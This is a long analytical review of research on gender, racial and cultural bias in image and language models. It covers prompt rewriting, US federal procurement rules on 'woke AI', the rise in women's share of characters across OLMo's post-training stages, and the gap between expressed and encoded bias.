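Many commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before they produce an image. Users usually can't switch this off, and they can't see the rewritten prompt on the companies' websites. Phan suspected that Gemini was rewriting prompts in this way.

Rewriting a prompt can add characteristics that the user left open, and these additions can be corrections or ordinary stereotypes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's revised prompts added "diverse", labels such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic", and "traditional", which appeared in 88 percent of the revised prompts about cooking. In an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), the rewriting turned "a cab driver" into an experienced driver with golden light on "his weathered face".

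*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each one without a country and in 31 combinations of language and place, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They measured cultural stereotyping in the revised wording, not the shares of different groups in the pictures.

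To measure how much naming a country changed the revision, the researchers compared each revised prompt with the one for the same scene without a country. On a scale where zero means identical in meaning, the US scored lowest, between 0.21 and 0.31 depending on the system, so it was closest to the default. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47.

A large change can be appropriate, since a living room in Finland may well look different. The researchers therefore also measured whether the additions came from a narrow vocabulary:

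flattening = (share of added words that are distinctive to the place + share of prompts containing at least one of its ten most distinctive words) / 2.

Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest. Their ten most distinctive words, including "snow" and "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts, whatever the subject. Prompts for Egypt included pyramids and pharaohs, and those for Mexico included sombreros and cactuses.

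Urman and colleagues tested whether the revision itself changed the pictures by giving the original and revised prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. The revised prompts raised the flattening score for descriptions of the pictures from 0.75 to 0.86 in one generator and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Kangaroos appeared in pictures of Australia, and cobblestones and pubs in pictures of the UK. This is good causal evidence, but it covers only one company's revisions for four English-speaking countries, plus a smaller study of Switzerland.

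The audit shows that a developer who retrains only the image generator may leave part of the problem in place. For example, counterbalancing pictures of Egyptian offices would help little if the revision step kept adding pyramids to the prompt. The audit doesn't show that prompt revision caused Gemini's errors, which came two years earlier in a system it didn't cover.

### The US rules on "woke AI"

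*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July, cites an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes these changes to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, which is more specific than anything Google has confirmed.

The order governs what federal agencies buy, not what companies may sell to others. It tells agencies to procure only large language models that follow two principles:

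- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system.

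Counterbalancing data could fall under the order. The order's opening section lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it opposes. The binding principle is narrower, and companies can comply by disclosing their instructions, specifications or evaluations. A developer that published its equity target would seem to have a reasonable defence. But the order doesn't define a neutral share of women among engineers, so supporters of mirroring and of parity could each claim to be neutral.

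The order also defines a large language model as one that responds in natural language, which leaves out the kind of image generator that helped to inspire the order. A memo of 11 December 2025 by the White House budget director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), partly fills this gap. In it, Vought tells agencies to use the guidance for image tools "where practicable".

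For language models, the memo requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about hidden instructions, training that affects accuracy and the results of bias tests, but it should avoid demanding the model's parameters. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules there too.

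Critics worried about the order's effects from the start. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's brief *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

Agencies put the rules into practice during 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its purchasing staff in May. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause on AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

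The agency issued the clause around the start of October, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause included changes that industry groups had requested and had an effective date of 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

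The Pentagon then issued guidance for its own purchasing leaders, as Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Vought's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

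## Reversed gender imbalance in language models: the evidence and its causes

When a prompt doesn't specify a worker's gender, recent language models tend to make the worker a woman more often than would be expected from workforce figures, even in jobs held mostly by men. Some researchers who measured this think developers caused it by correcting too strongly for an older bias towards men. The pattern is well documented in stories about people at work, but its cause is much less certain. Stories about animals show almost the opposite pattern.

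### Ten models and 106 occupations

Chen and colleagues sent their story request, which asked for the main character's full name, to ten models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. They ran 75 separate chats for each of 106 occupations, which gave them 7,950 stories per model. Most of the models made the main character a woman in between 65 and just over 80 percent of their stories.

In all ten models' stories, men made up a smaller share of the characters than of the US workforce. The average gap ranged from 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B to 29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. In the median occupation, men were less than 20 percent of each model's characters, compared with 47 percent of US workers. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Most of the lawyers were women, although people rate the job as neutral or slightly male.

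The choice of country doesn't seem to explain the result. Gadhia and colleagues cite a master's thesis that found a similar lean towards women when it compared models with Swiss labour statistics.

The size of the surplus depends on how researchers collect the stories. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports an average gender gap of only about 2 percent, although women were still the larger group more often than men. With the paper's correction method, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. If each story had been an independent coin toss, only about four occupations would have tied, so the model was probably balancing the genders across its stories.

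### Which majorities the models reversed

Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, and checked whether the majority gender in each model's profiles matched the workforce. The majority was reversed in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, from male to female in 20 and from female to male in seven.

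Women are 23 percent of US chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women (59 to 100 percent). Three of the four did the same for chemists and doctors. Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. It made 85 percent of software developers women, compared with 20 percent in the workforce, and 78 percent of engineers, compared with 15 percent.

The count of 20 reversals towards women against seven towards men overstates the lean towards women. Women are about 36 percent of workers in the median occupation in the sample, so most of the 41 occupations have a male majority, which can reverse only towards women. Even a model that reversed majorities at random would produce more reversals towards women.

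In the other 137 combinations, the models kept the real-world majority gender and often enlarged its share. For example, they raised men's share of truck driving, construction and electrical work. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, so a reversal in these models can make a mostly male job entirely female.

The audit's average shows women modestly overrepresented, while its pooled regression gives a level shift of −6.1 points. Both can be true, because the shift applies only to an occupation with about 36 percent women, and gains elsewhere can raise the average without changing it. The models also differ:

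| Model | Level shift for women (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 |
| All four pooled | −6.1 |

The simple average of the four shifts would be +4.8, a lean towards women, so the lean towards men comes from the pooling alone. Gemini also has both the most reversals and the only negative shift, which is odd. This may be because van der Linden and colleagues used a fitting method that gives less weight to unusual occupations. If Gemini's engineers and software developers counted as unusual, the method would reduce the influence of the cases that matter here.

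The individual reversals are better evidence than either summary. Each is based on 10,000 profiles, or 1,000 for DeepSeek, so chance can't account for them. But they all come from one prompt, which asked the models to fill in a form.

### Black workers lost ground too

Black workers were almost absent from these profiles. Averaged over occupations and models, they were 9 percentage points below their share of the workforce and White workers were 31 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. If developers had raised the share of every group that older models neglected, Black workers should have gained along with women.

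A loss of nine percentage points is large for a group with a small share to begin with. In an occupation where about 11 percent of workers are Black, Black people make up less than 1 percent of the profiles, according to the pooled curve. GPT-4 depicted Black workers mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver.

The gains were just as uneven. The share of Asian people was 87 points too high among Mistral's biologists and 82 points too high among DeepSeek's librarians. Gemini's spread of profiles across racial groups was the closest to the workforce's, yet it made 99.9 percent of housekeepers and 96 percent of cooks Hispanic. It also underrepresented Black workers about as much as the other three models did.

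Double counting Hispanic workers in the workforce tables explains some of the White deficit but much less of the Black one, because most Hispanic workers in the US figures are White.

These results are hard to explain by a general policy of favouring minorities. They look more like stereotypes about who cleans houses and who studies biology. A developer could still have corrected for gender and ignored race, or tried to correct for race and failed.

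### OLMo before and after post-training

Companies rarely release the intermediate versions of their models, so researchers studying GPT-4 or Gemini can't tell at which stage of training the lean towards women appeared. They can look for the lean at each stage of OLMo's training, because the Allen Institute publishes those versions.

Thaler and colleagues tested three versions of the first OLMo model: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct version, which also went through preference tuning. They gave each version 23 prompts for each of 220 occupations, with four sampling settings and 50 responses per combination, which produced more than three million texts in total. The base model under-represented women, much as its training text did, but the Instruct version over-represented them in most occupations.

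The table shows how far each version was from an even split, in percentage points, in some of the 22 sectors.

| Sector | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 38 | 1 | 20 |
| Management | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Construction and extraction | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Healthcare support | 2 | 25 | 37 |

These distances have no sign, but the other results make the direction fairly clear. In engineering, which started heavily male, fine-tuning brought the balance almost exactly to parity, and preference tuning then moved it well past parity, towards female. Healthcare support started near parity and became more female at each stage. Construction moved towards parity but probably stayed mostly male.

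Gadhia and colleagues followed OLMo 3, a model from late 2025, through three stages of post-training. They had each version write 2,400 stories about characters in 15 occupations, using prompts that left the character's gender open. They then used a regression to compare the odds of a female character after each stage with the odds in the base model. The last column of the table shows the share of women each odds ratio would imply for an occupation in which the base model made half of the characters women.

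| Version | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Women's share, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| After preference tuning | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues describe a rise at every stage. The jump from the base model is clear, but the intervals for the three stages after it overlap so much that the last two increases could be due to chance. About three quarters of the total rise, measured in log-odds, had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

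Other factors affected the odds of a woman as much as the training stage did. A university degree in the prompt doubled those odds. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplied them by about 2.6, according to the regression estimate, which is more than supervised fine-tuning did. Occupation had the largest effect. Compared with artists, the odds were 8.2 times as high for secretaries and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters.

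The first OLMo base model wrote mostly about men, while the OLMo 3 base model already overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. This difference bears on the cause of the reversal. The final 15 occupations exaggerate the overrepresentation a little, because the researchers deliberately included jobs that men mostly hold but the base model assigned to women. That selection doesn't affect the result for the 84 candidates.

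The prompts may explain part of the difference. Thaler and colleagues gave the first base model neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the engineer". The OLMo 3 prompt introduced a personal narrative and mentioned name, gender and ethnicity as details to fill in, which could encourage a less conventional choice.

### Female animals almost vanish

Models that favour women in stories about workers do not favour female characters in every kind of story. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to write up to three sentences continuing a line in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a bear going to the river. They used seven animals and four places. Of the 23,800 stories, 40.6 percent used "he" for the animal and 2.2 percent used "she". The rest used "it" or "they", or repeated the animal's name.

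An earlier survey gave 1,327 people nearly the same line. The last column excludes stories that did not specify the animal's gender.

| Writer | Male (%) | Female (%) | No gender (%) | Female share where gendered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 11.5 | 3.2 | 85.3 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 62.0 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2 | 2.8 | 57.0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 33.0 | 3 |
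| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 | 1.7 | 35.6 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 71.9 | 1 |
| People | 39.8 | 13.4 | 46.7 | 25 |

More than half of the female animals were cats. Bears were female in only eight of 3,400 stories.

Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to make the animal female. But the survey used only the river story, and 2.8 percent of the animals in the models' river stories were female. For river stories alone, the gap is a little under five times, which is still very large.

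GPT-4o is the most informative case because Chen and colleagues tested it too. In the stories about workers that it generated for their study, the share of women was on average 19 percentage points above the workforce figure. In the animal stories, its animals were male 14 times as often as female. Whatever raised the number of women in its stories about lawyers did not make female characters more common in general.

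In UW iSchool's *AI nearly erases female animal characters in kids' stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that the animals differ because companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have almost erased female animals as a result. She presents this as a hypothesis, since researchers studying the models "can only poke at them from the outside".

Neutral wording seems to have displaced many of the characters most likely to be female. The best evidence comes from cats in the river stories, where they were the animal that people most often made female. The models avoided giving cats a gender 89 percent of the time, while people did so 53 percent of the time.

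But "it" is also ordinary English for an animal, and people avoided gender in nearly half of their stories without any company's guidance. The more neutral models also did not consistently have a smaller share of females among their gendered animals. OLMo 3, the most neutral of the six, came closest to people in that share, while GPT-5.1, the least neutral, almost never wrote "she".

The requests differed too. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, while a bear in a three-sentence story needs neither a name nor a pronoun. If a model produces a surplus of women because it overuses certain female names, that surplus would not extend to an unnamed bear. Finkley and colleagues did not run their prompt with human characters, as they acknowledge, so their study can't separate the effect of the animal from the effect of the wording.

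### Decisions about applicants

Evidence from hiring and lending points towards women again, but it concerns how models treat people whose gender they already know. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models act as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers. Another model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application. For gender, the versions might differ only in the pronouns and in a first name, such as Neil or Neila. The size of a bias was

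effect = acceptance rate with the attribute − acceptance rate without it.

The researchers counted a bias only if it was statistically significant and the model seldom cited the attribute in its written reasoning. All 22 gender biases they found favoured women, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and all 21 racial biases favoured minorities.

The count of 22 to zero overstates the imbalance because it treats different ways of signalling gender as separate biases. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for four of the 22 in hiring alone. The 22 biases come from 13 of the 21 combinations of model and task. All 13 point the same way, which is still strong evidence of a consistent lean in these tests.

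The preference for women may not extend to other jobs. The hiring test used a single job description, for a software engineer, and a model might favour women there because they are scarce in the field. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that the direction of a bias could partly reflect other differences between the applications. Chen and colleagues cite an older study that found the reverse, in which models choosing among candidates for 40 occupations preferred White male names.

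Training that rewards favourable treatment of women might produce both this lean and the surplus of women in stories. But Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, so we can't tell from their results whether post-training caused either.

### Did developers do it on purpose?

Chen and colleagues think developers may have tried to correct for the historical shortage of women and overcorrected. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety measures in some models shift the gender balance too far. This explanation requires both that post-training raised women's share and that someone intended it to, and the evidence is much stronger for the first than for the second.

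Women's share was higher after post-training in both generations of OLMo, but the comparison is weakened because both teams changed the prompt along with the model. Base models got the beginning of a text to continue, and post-trained versions got a question or an instruction. The largest jump in OLMo 3 coincided with this change in prompt.

The clearest evidence comes from preference tuning, the later training step in the first OLMo model. Thaler and colleagues used the same style of prompt before and after this step, and the share of women among the model's engineers still rose from near half to well above it.

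Chen and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, the older model whose output was mostly about men, is weaker. GPT-2 XL is far smaller than GPT-4o, was trained on different text and was never trained to follow requests. Any of these differences could have changed the gender balance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, let alone that of a deliberate correction within it.

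Van der Linden and colleagues link Gemini's reversals to tuning for diversity, which they call documented. Their source is Google's 2024 blog post explaining the pictures made by Gemini's image generator, whereas the profiles came from a later language model. Google could well have done something similar for text, but the post does not establish that.

#### What the training data contain

A deliberate correction might have left traces in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7 percent. A model that copied this balance would write about women 52 percent of the time, which is far too small a lean to explain why the odds of the model writing about a woman more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the data lean the other way, towards men.

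Both findings count against a large, obvious correction, but neither rules out a small one. The word count covers all 2.1 million examples, most of which have nothing to do with invented workers. Suppose 10,000 of them were stories with 20 gendered words each, and 80 percent of those words were female. These stories would make up less than half a percent of the examples and contribute 120,000 words to the female surplus, less than the 172,000 that Gadhia and colleagues found. But they would be the examples most like the test prompts, so perhaps they mattered most.

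For the occupation count, the researchers used the text of the user's request to decide whether each mention was male or female. But fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to produce the answers, and their gender balance could be quite different.

The data for the first OLMo model raise a similar puzzle. In its fine-tuning examples, 61 percent of the gendered words near occupations were male. Matching that ratio would have brought the model closer to parity but not past it.

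#### The base model's lean

OLMo 3's base model gave women more than their share of the workforce before post-training began. The kind of text developers use in post-training may still have caused this imbalance, because the base model had already seen a good deal of it. According to Ettinger and colleagues, about 6 percent of the midtraining text was instruction data, including 1.1 billion tokens from Tulu 3, a collection made for supervised fine-tuning.

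The imbalance could still come from a correction made outside the Allen Institute. Developers often use other companies' models to write example answers for training. If those models already favoured women, the examples could pass on the imbalance, whether it began as a deliberate correction or by accident. No one has traced it back through these earlier models.

#### How a slight preference can grow

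Preference tuning may have raised women's share in the first OLMo model by accident. Thaler and colleagues found that male words outnumbered female ones in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was larger in the rejected answers (20.4 percent) than in the accepted ones (12.8 percent).

Even though both sets lean male, the difference between them can push the model towards women. In direct preference optimisation, the method behind both generations of OLMo, the ideal result for a choice between two otherwise equal stories is

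new odds of a woman = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is how often raters prefer the story about a woman, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose raters prefer the woman's story 52 percent of the time and β is 0.1, a common setting. The odds of a woman then rise by a factor of 2.2. If the model began at 50 percent, it would end at 69.

Real training usually stops short of this ideal, and two stories never differ only in gender, but the example still shows why the size of a shift is poor evidence that anyone intended it. Raters might slightly prefer stories about women because those stories seem fresher or warmer, and no one would notice a 52 to 48 preference in the data.

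This can't be the whole explanation for OLMo 3, where most of the rise came before preference tuning. Its final stage, reinforcement learning, used tasks whose answers a program can check, which gives developers little opportunity to correct the gender of fictional workers. If the small further rise at that stage is real, it is a side effect of training for something else.

Deliberate correction remains possible, especially in commercial models. The contrast with animals partly fits this explanation, since companies have good reason to test stories about doctors and engineers and little reason to test stories about bears. But the same contrast would appear if the surplus of women came from names, and a broad effort at fair representation would hardly explain the near-absence of Black workers. On present evidence, post-training probably increased the number of women in these stories, but there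 is no good evidence that developers intended women to be the majority.

### An experiment that would decide it

OLMo 3 makes a direct test possible. Researchers could repeat its midtraining without the instruction data, then post-train copies of the resulting base model, making one change to the original post-training for each copy. Another copy would get the original data for comparison.

| Change to the post-training data | What it would mean if women's share no longer rose |
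|---|---|
| Swap the gender of invented people at random in the example answers | The characters in those answers caused the rise |
| Match the genders within each pair of preferred and rejected answers | Raters' preferences caused it |
| Remove examples and rating rules written to improve representation | Deliberate correction caused it |

If the rise persisted under each of the three changes, the most likely cause would be a tendency in the base model that post-training strengthened. If it persisted under the last change but not the other two, the correction would have been unintentional. Several changes could each remove part of the rise, so the researchers would also need copies of the model that combine them.

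To avoid the weaknesses of the earlier studies, every version, including the base model, should continue the same story openings, since post-trained models can also continue text. Only half of the openings should introduce the character by name. Including animals would show whether the difference between GPT-4o's lawyers and its bears comes from the names or from the characters being human. Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can end with different gender balances.

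The last change in the table depends on records that outsiders may not have. A data set can contain a thousand stories about female engineers without noting why someone chose them, and instructions to raters are often private. Researchers could search OLMo's published data for such examples, but only OpenAI and Google could identify and remove the material for GPT-4o and Gemini and retrain the models.

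## A larger share with the same stereotypes

A model can write about more women without changing how it describes them. In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, occupations kept much the same order from most male to most female even though women were the majority overall. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training did less to vary the content of stories about women than of stories about men. The number of women and their portrayal are separate factors:

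share of outputs with a given portrayal of women = share of women × how often women get that portrayal.

Counterbalancing data usually targets the share of women. The model's portrayal of them stays the same or shifts towards the way the new text happens to describe them.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, 20 of them about women. The engineer mentors colleagues in 60 percent of the stories about women and 20 percent of the stories about men, which makes 12 female mentors and 16 male ones. If further training raises women's share of the stories to 50 percent and changes nothing else, there will be 30 female mentors and 10 male ones. Women and men will then appear equally often, but women will still be three times as likely to be mentors, and their share of all mentors will have risen from 43 to 75 percent.

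### Finding differences when the prompt names no gender

Many tests of portrayal ask for a woman explicitly, so any stereotypes could be a reaction to the prompt. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, developed a method for prompts that leave gender open:

1. The model writes personas and biographies for an occupation. Some prompts specify a woman, a man or a non-binary person, and others don't mention gender.
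2. A program assigns a gender to each text by counting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs."
3. A statistical test finds the words that distinguish women's texts from men's within each occupation.
4. The researchers compare the word lists from the open prompts with those from the prompts that specified a gender.

The test in the third step gives each word a score:

z = (log-odds of the word in women's texts − log-odds in men's texts) / standard error.

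A word counts as distinctive of women if it scores 1.96 or above. The researchers added background word counts from general English and from the generated texts, which keeps common words like "the" off the lists. Some words will still pass this threshold by chance, so a single word is weak evidence unless similar words appear across occupations and models.

For the last step, software represents each word as an embedding, finds its closest match on another list and averages the distances:

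bias score = average distance to the list for specified women − average distance to the list for specified men.

A negative score means that the words are closer to those the model uses when someone asks for a woman.

### More women, described differently

Mickel and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on 63 occupations, with 100 texts for each of two open prompts. On average, women outnumbered men and exceeded their share of the US workforce, especially in the two newer models. Plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians were exceptions and stayed mostly male, much as in older models. In seven occupations, including nurse, secretary and receptionist, none of the three models varied the gender. GPT-3.5 and Llama never included non-binary people, and GPT-4o-mini included them in fewer than half of the occupations.

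Mickel and colleagues report standard errors below 0.3 percentage points for these shares, which is too small. With 200 texts, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The published values match the result of dividing the standard deviation by 200 instead of by the square root of 200. The general lean towards women is too widespread for this error to matter, but a difference of a few points in one occupation could easily be chance.

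To have enough texts about both genders to compare their portrayal, the researchers kept only occupations in which each gender made up at least 10 percent of the texts. This left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations and removed the most lopsided ones, such as nursing. In every remaining occupation and all three models, the words used for women were closer to those used when a woman was specified, and the words used for men were closer to those used when a man was specified. The models' choice of pronoun was evidently related to the rest of the biography.

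The score probably overstates the stereotyping, though. The researchers removed pronouns before calculating it, but the published lists for software engineers still include names such as Alice and Lucas and the words "female" and "male". These words would make lists for the same gender more similar even if the biographies were otherwise identical.

A separate analysis of themes avoids most of this problem because it excluded names. Mickel and colleagues sorted the distinctive words into 1,500 clusters and examined 30 that recurred across occupations in every model and were strongly associated with one gender. Clusters about empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy were associated with women, and one about sports was associated with men. In the paper's first version, they grouped words by hand and also found that care, resilience and appearance were more typical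 of women. Words about family were more typical of men, contrary to the stereotype.

The lists for software engineers show the contrast more concretely. These are a few of the words, from prompts with and without a specified gender:

| Model | Distinctive of women | Distinctive of men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | diversity, barriers, discrimination, inspire | games, technical, google, gamer |
| GPT-4o-mini | mentorship, imposter, stanford, award | gaming, github, java, startup |
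| Llama 3.1 | phd, advocate, yoga, empathetic | python, beard, hoodies, introverted |

The typical woman here has a doctorate and a prize, has overcome obstacles and helps others do the same, while the typical man writes code and plays video games. A general pattern can still fail in a particular job. For example, many of the words about appearance in Llama's lists describe male engineers.

Mickel and colleagues also report that the gendered descriptions were stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. The evidence is weak, because the p-values are 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men and the comparison covers only two models.

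### Does a larger share multiply the harm?

From these results, Mickel and colleagues argue that raising women's share can spread harmful portrayals:

1. Models describe women in ways that reinforce stereotypes.
2. A correction that only adds women leaves those descriptions in place.
3. More women therefore means more stereotyped descriptions.
4. So the correction may do more harm than good.

The first premise is not obvious, because many of the descriptions are flattering. Mickel and colleagues reply that praise can also do harm. Stories about resilient women can make discrimination look like something each woman should overcome by effort, and stories about women who champion diversity suggest that this work is women's responsibility. They cite research finding that women already face pressure to do it in their workplaces. A critic could answer that a girl who reads about a prize-winning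 engineer may want to become an engineer herself. Both effects are plausible, and they could occur in the same reader.

The step from the third line to the fourth is the weakest. In the invented example, the number of women engineers who mentored someone rose from 12 to 30 and the number who didn't rose from 8 to 20. Readers therefore see far more women engineers, but the proportion who fit the stereotype stays at 60 percent. If readers' beliefs depend on how many stereotyped women they encounter, the correction makes things worse. If their beliefs depend on the proportion, they may become surer of the stereotype without holding a more extreme version of it.

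The argument is more convincing against overshoot. Both increases add stereotyped descriptions, but going from 20 to 50 percent women probably does more for visibility than going from 50 to 80, because readers who already see women in half the stories learn little from seeing more.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates what a system does from its effects in the world, and counts an output as a representational harm when those effects entrench a harmful social hierarchy. Word counts can't show whether that happens. Mickel and colleagues measured the outputs but relied on earlier social science for the effects and did not test readers.

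An experiment could vary the share of women independently of how the genders are described. Four groups would read stories in which either 20 or 50 percent of the engineers are women, with either the model's usual descriptions or the same descriptions shuffled between the genders. Afterwards, participants would estimate women's share of the occupation, rate male and female engineers on skill and warmth, and choose whom to ask to run a diversity programme. Younger participants could also report their interest in engineering as a job.

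If the harm multiplies, the group that read more stories about women with the usual descriptions should stereotype women more than the group that read fewer. To show that the correction does more harm than good, the experiment would also have to find a worse overall outcome, such as in career interest or hiring choices. The image experiments by Kay and colleagues found only small changes in people's beliefs about women's share, so the experiment would need many participants and repeated exposure.

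For now, the argument identifies a risk but doesn't show a net loss. In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues warn against using their findings as a reason not to correct bias.

### Expressed and encoded bias

A correction can also change a model's answers while leaving the associations behind them largely intact. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts to measure both the answers and the associations in Llama 3.1 8B and two other open models.

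The prompts were neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse", with 14 professions and six ways of referring to the person. Each model continued every opening ten times, which gave 60 texts per profession. Expressed bias was

expressed bias = (texts about women − texts about men) / all texts,

where the total includes texts that never reveal a gender.

To measure encoded bias, the researchers looked at the numbers inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation. Bouchouchi and colleagues compared the representations of word pairs such as "woman" and "man", and averaged the differences to get a direction that stands for gender. They then measured how far each prompt lay along it:

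encoded score = average over the six openings of (representation · gender direction).

A positive score means that the model represents the profession as more female. "Nurse" and "librarian" scored high, while "electrician" and "programmer" scored low. The professions' scores varied much more than their scores along random directions. Diseases, included as a control, showed no such pattern.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples adapted from data sets about gender bias. In Llama, expressed bias for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. The spread of encoded scores shrank only slightly and stayed above the random range. The professions' order along the gender direction still matched the original model's outputs.

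The model could have reached the electrician score of −0.17 without writing about women nearly as often as men. The score means about ten more texts about men than about women out of 60. Ten texts about men and 50 with no gender would give the same score, with no female electricians at all. Bouchouchi and colleagues report that the texts became more neutral overall, so at least some of the improvement probably came from avoiding gender.

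Removing the gender direction from the original model's representations reduced how sharply it separated the professions by gender, from 0.44 to 0.08 on one measure. This is good evidence that the model uses the encoded association when it writes.

The associations returned when the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to describe people in the style of the 1950s, with that era's gender roles. This is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it seems, because the prompt asked for the stereotypes. If a model couldn't describe the 1950s, that would show a gap in its knowledge rather than fairness. Erasing every encoded association would be a poor goal for the same reason, because a model needs some of them, such as the fact that most nurses are women, to answer questions about nursing.

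The results for bedtime stories are more worrying. Fine-tuning reduced the bias in short reading texts for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08, but it did not reduce the bias in bedtime stories about the same professions when the model was given no special instruction. A developer who tested only short completions would have thought the correction had worked.

Other studies have found similar gaps between tests and ordinary use. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety training suppresses stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests but not in other tasks. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models that interpret pictures encoded nurses and florists as female, but several called them male when the picture was unclear and the models had to choose a gender. The base models already had this mismatch, and post-training increased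 it.

However, post-training doesn't always separate encoded bias from expressed bias. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared encoded and expressed stereotypes in BERT and two versions of Llama 2, and found that they matched most closely in the Llama 2 version trained as a chatbot.

### Reversing a stereotype while still relying on gender

*SPAGBias* shows that a reversal can coexist with the old pattern. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 very short stories in which a man and a woman interact in one of 62 places, and GPT-4o labelled each character's role. In private places such as kitchens and garages, 44 percent of the men were leaders, compared with 35 percent of the women. In public places, more women than men were leaders (36 versus 31 percent), and half the men only observed.

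In the same public stories, GPT-4 made women the leaders more often but still gave men more agency. On a grammatical measure of who performs the actions, men scored 0.93 and women 0.68.

The study also tested three models' advice to a planning committee on which of two facilities to build in a community with a known gender balance. The facilities included stereotyped places such as a sports field and a beauty salon. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the community's gender balance made no difference. GPT-4's two ratios were 0.00 and 0.12. Links between gender and places appeared as a reason in 94.5 percent of its answers.

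A planner who always gave the sports field to the mostly female community would reverse the stereotype, but gender would still decide what each community got. The odds ratio would effectively be just as far from 1. One could object that men and women may want different facilities and that a planner should account for this. *SPAGBias* argues that building for the stereotype makes it harder for anyone to depart from it. Asking residents what they want would be better than inferring it from their gender in either direction.

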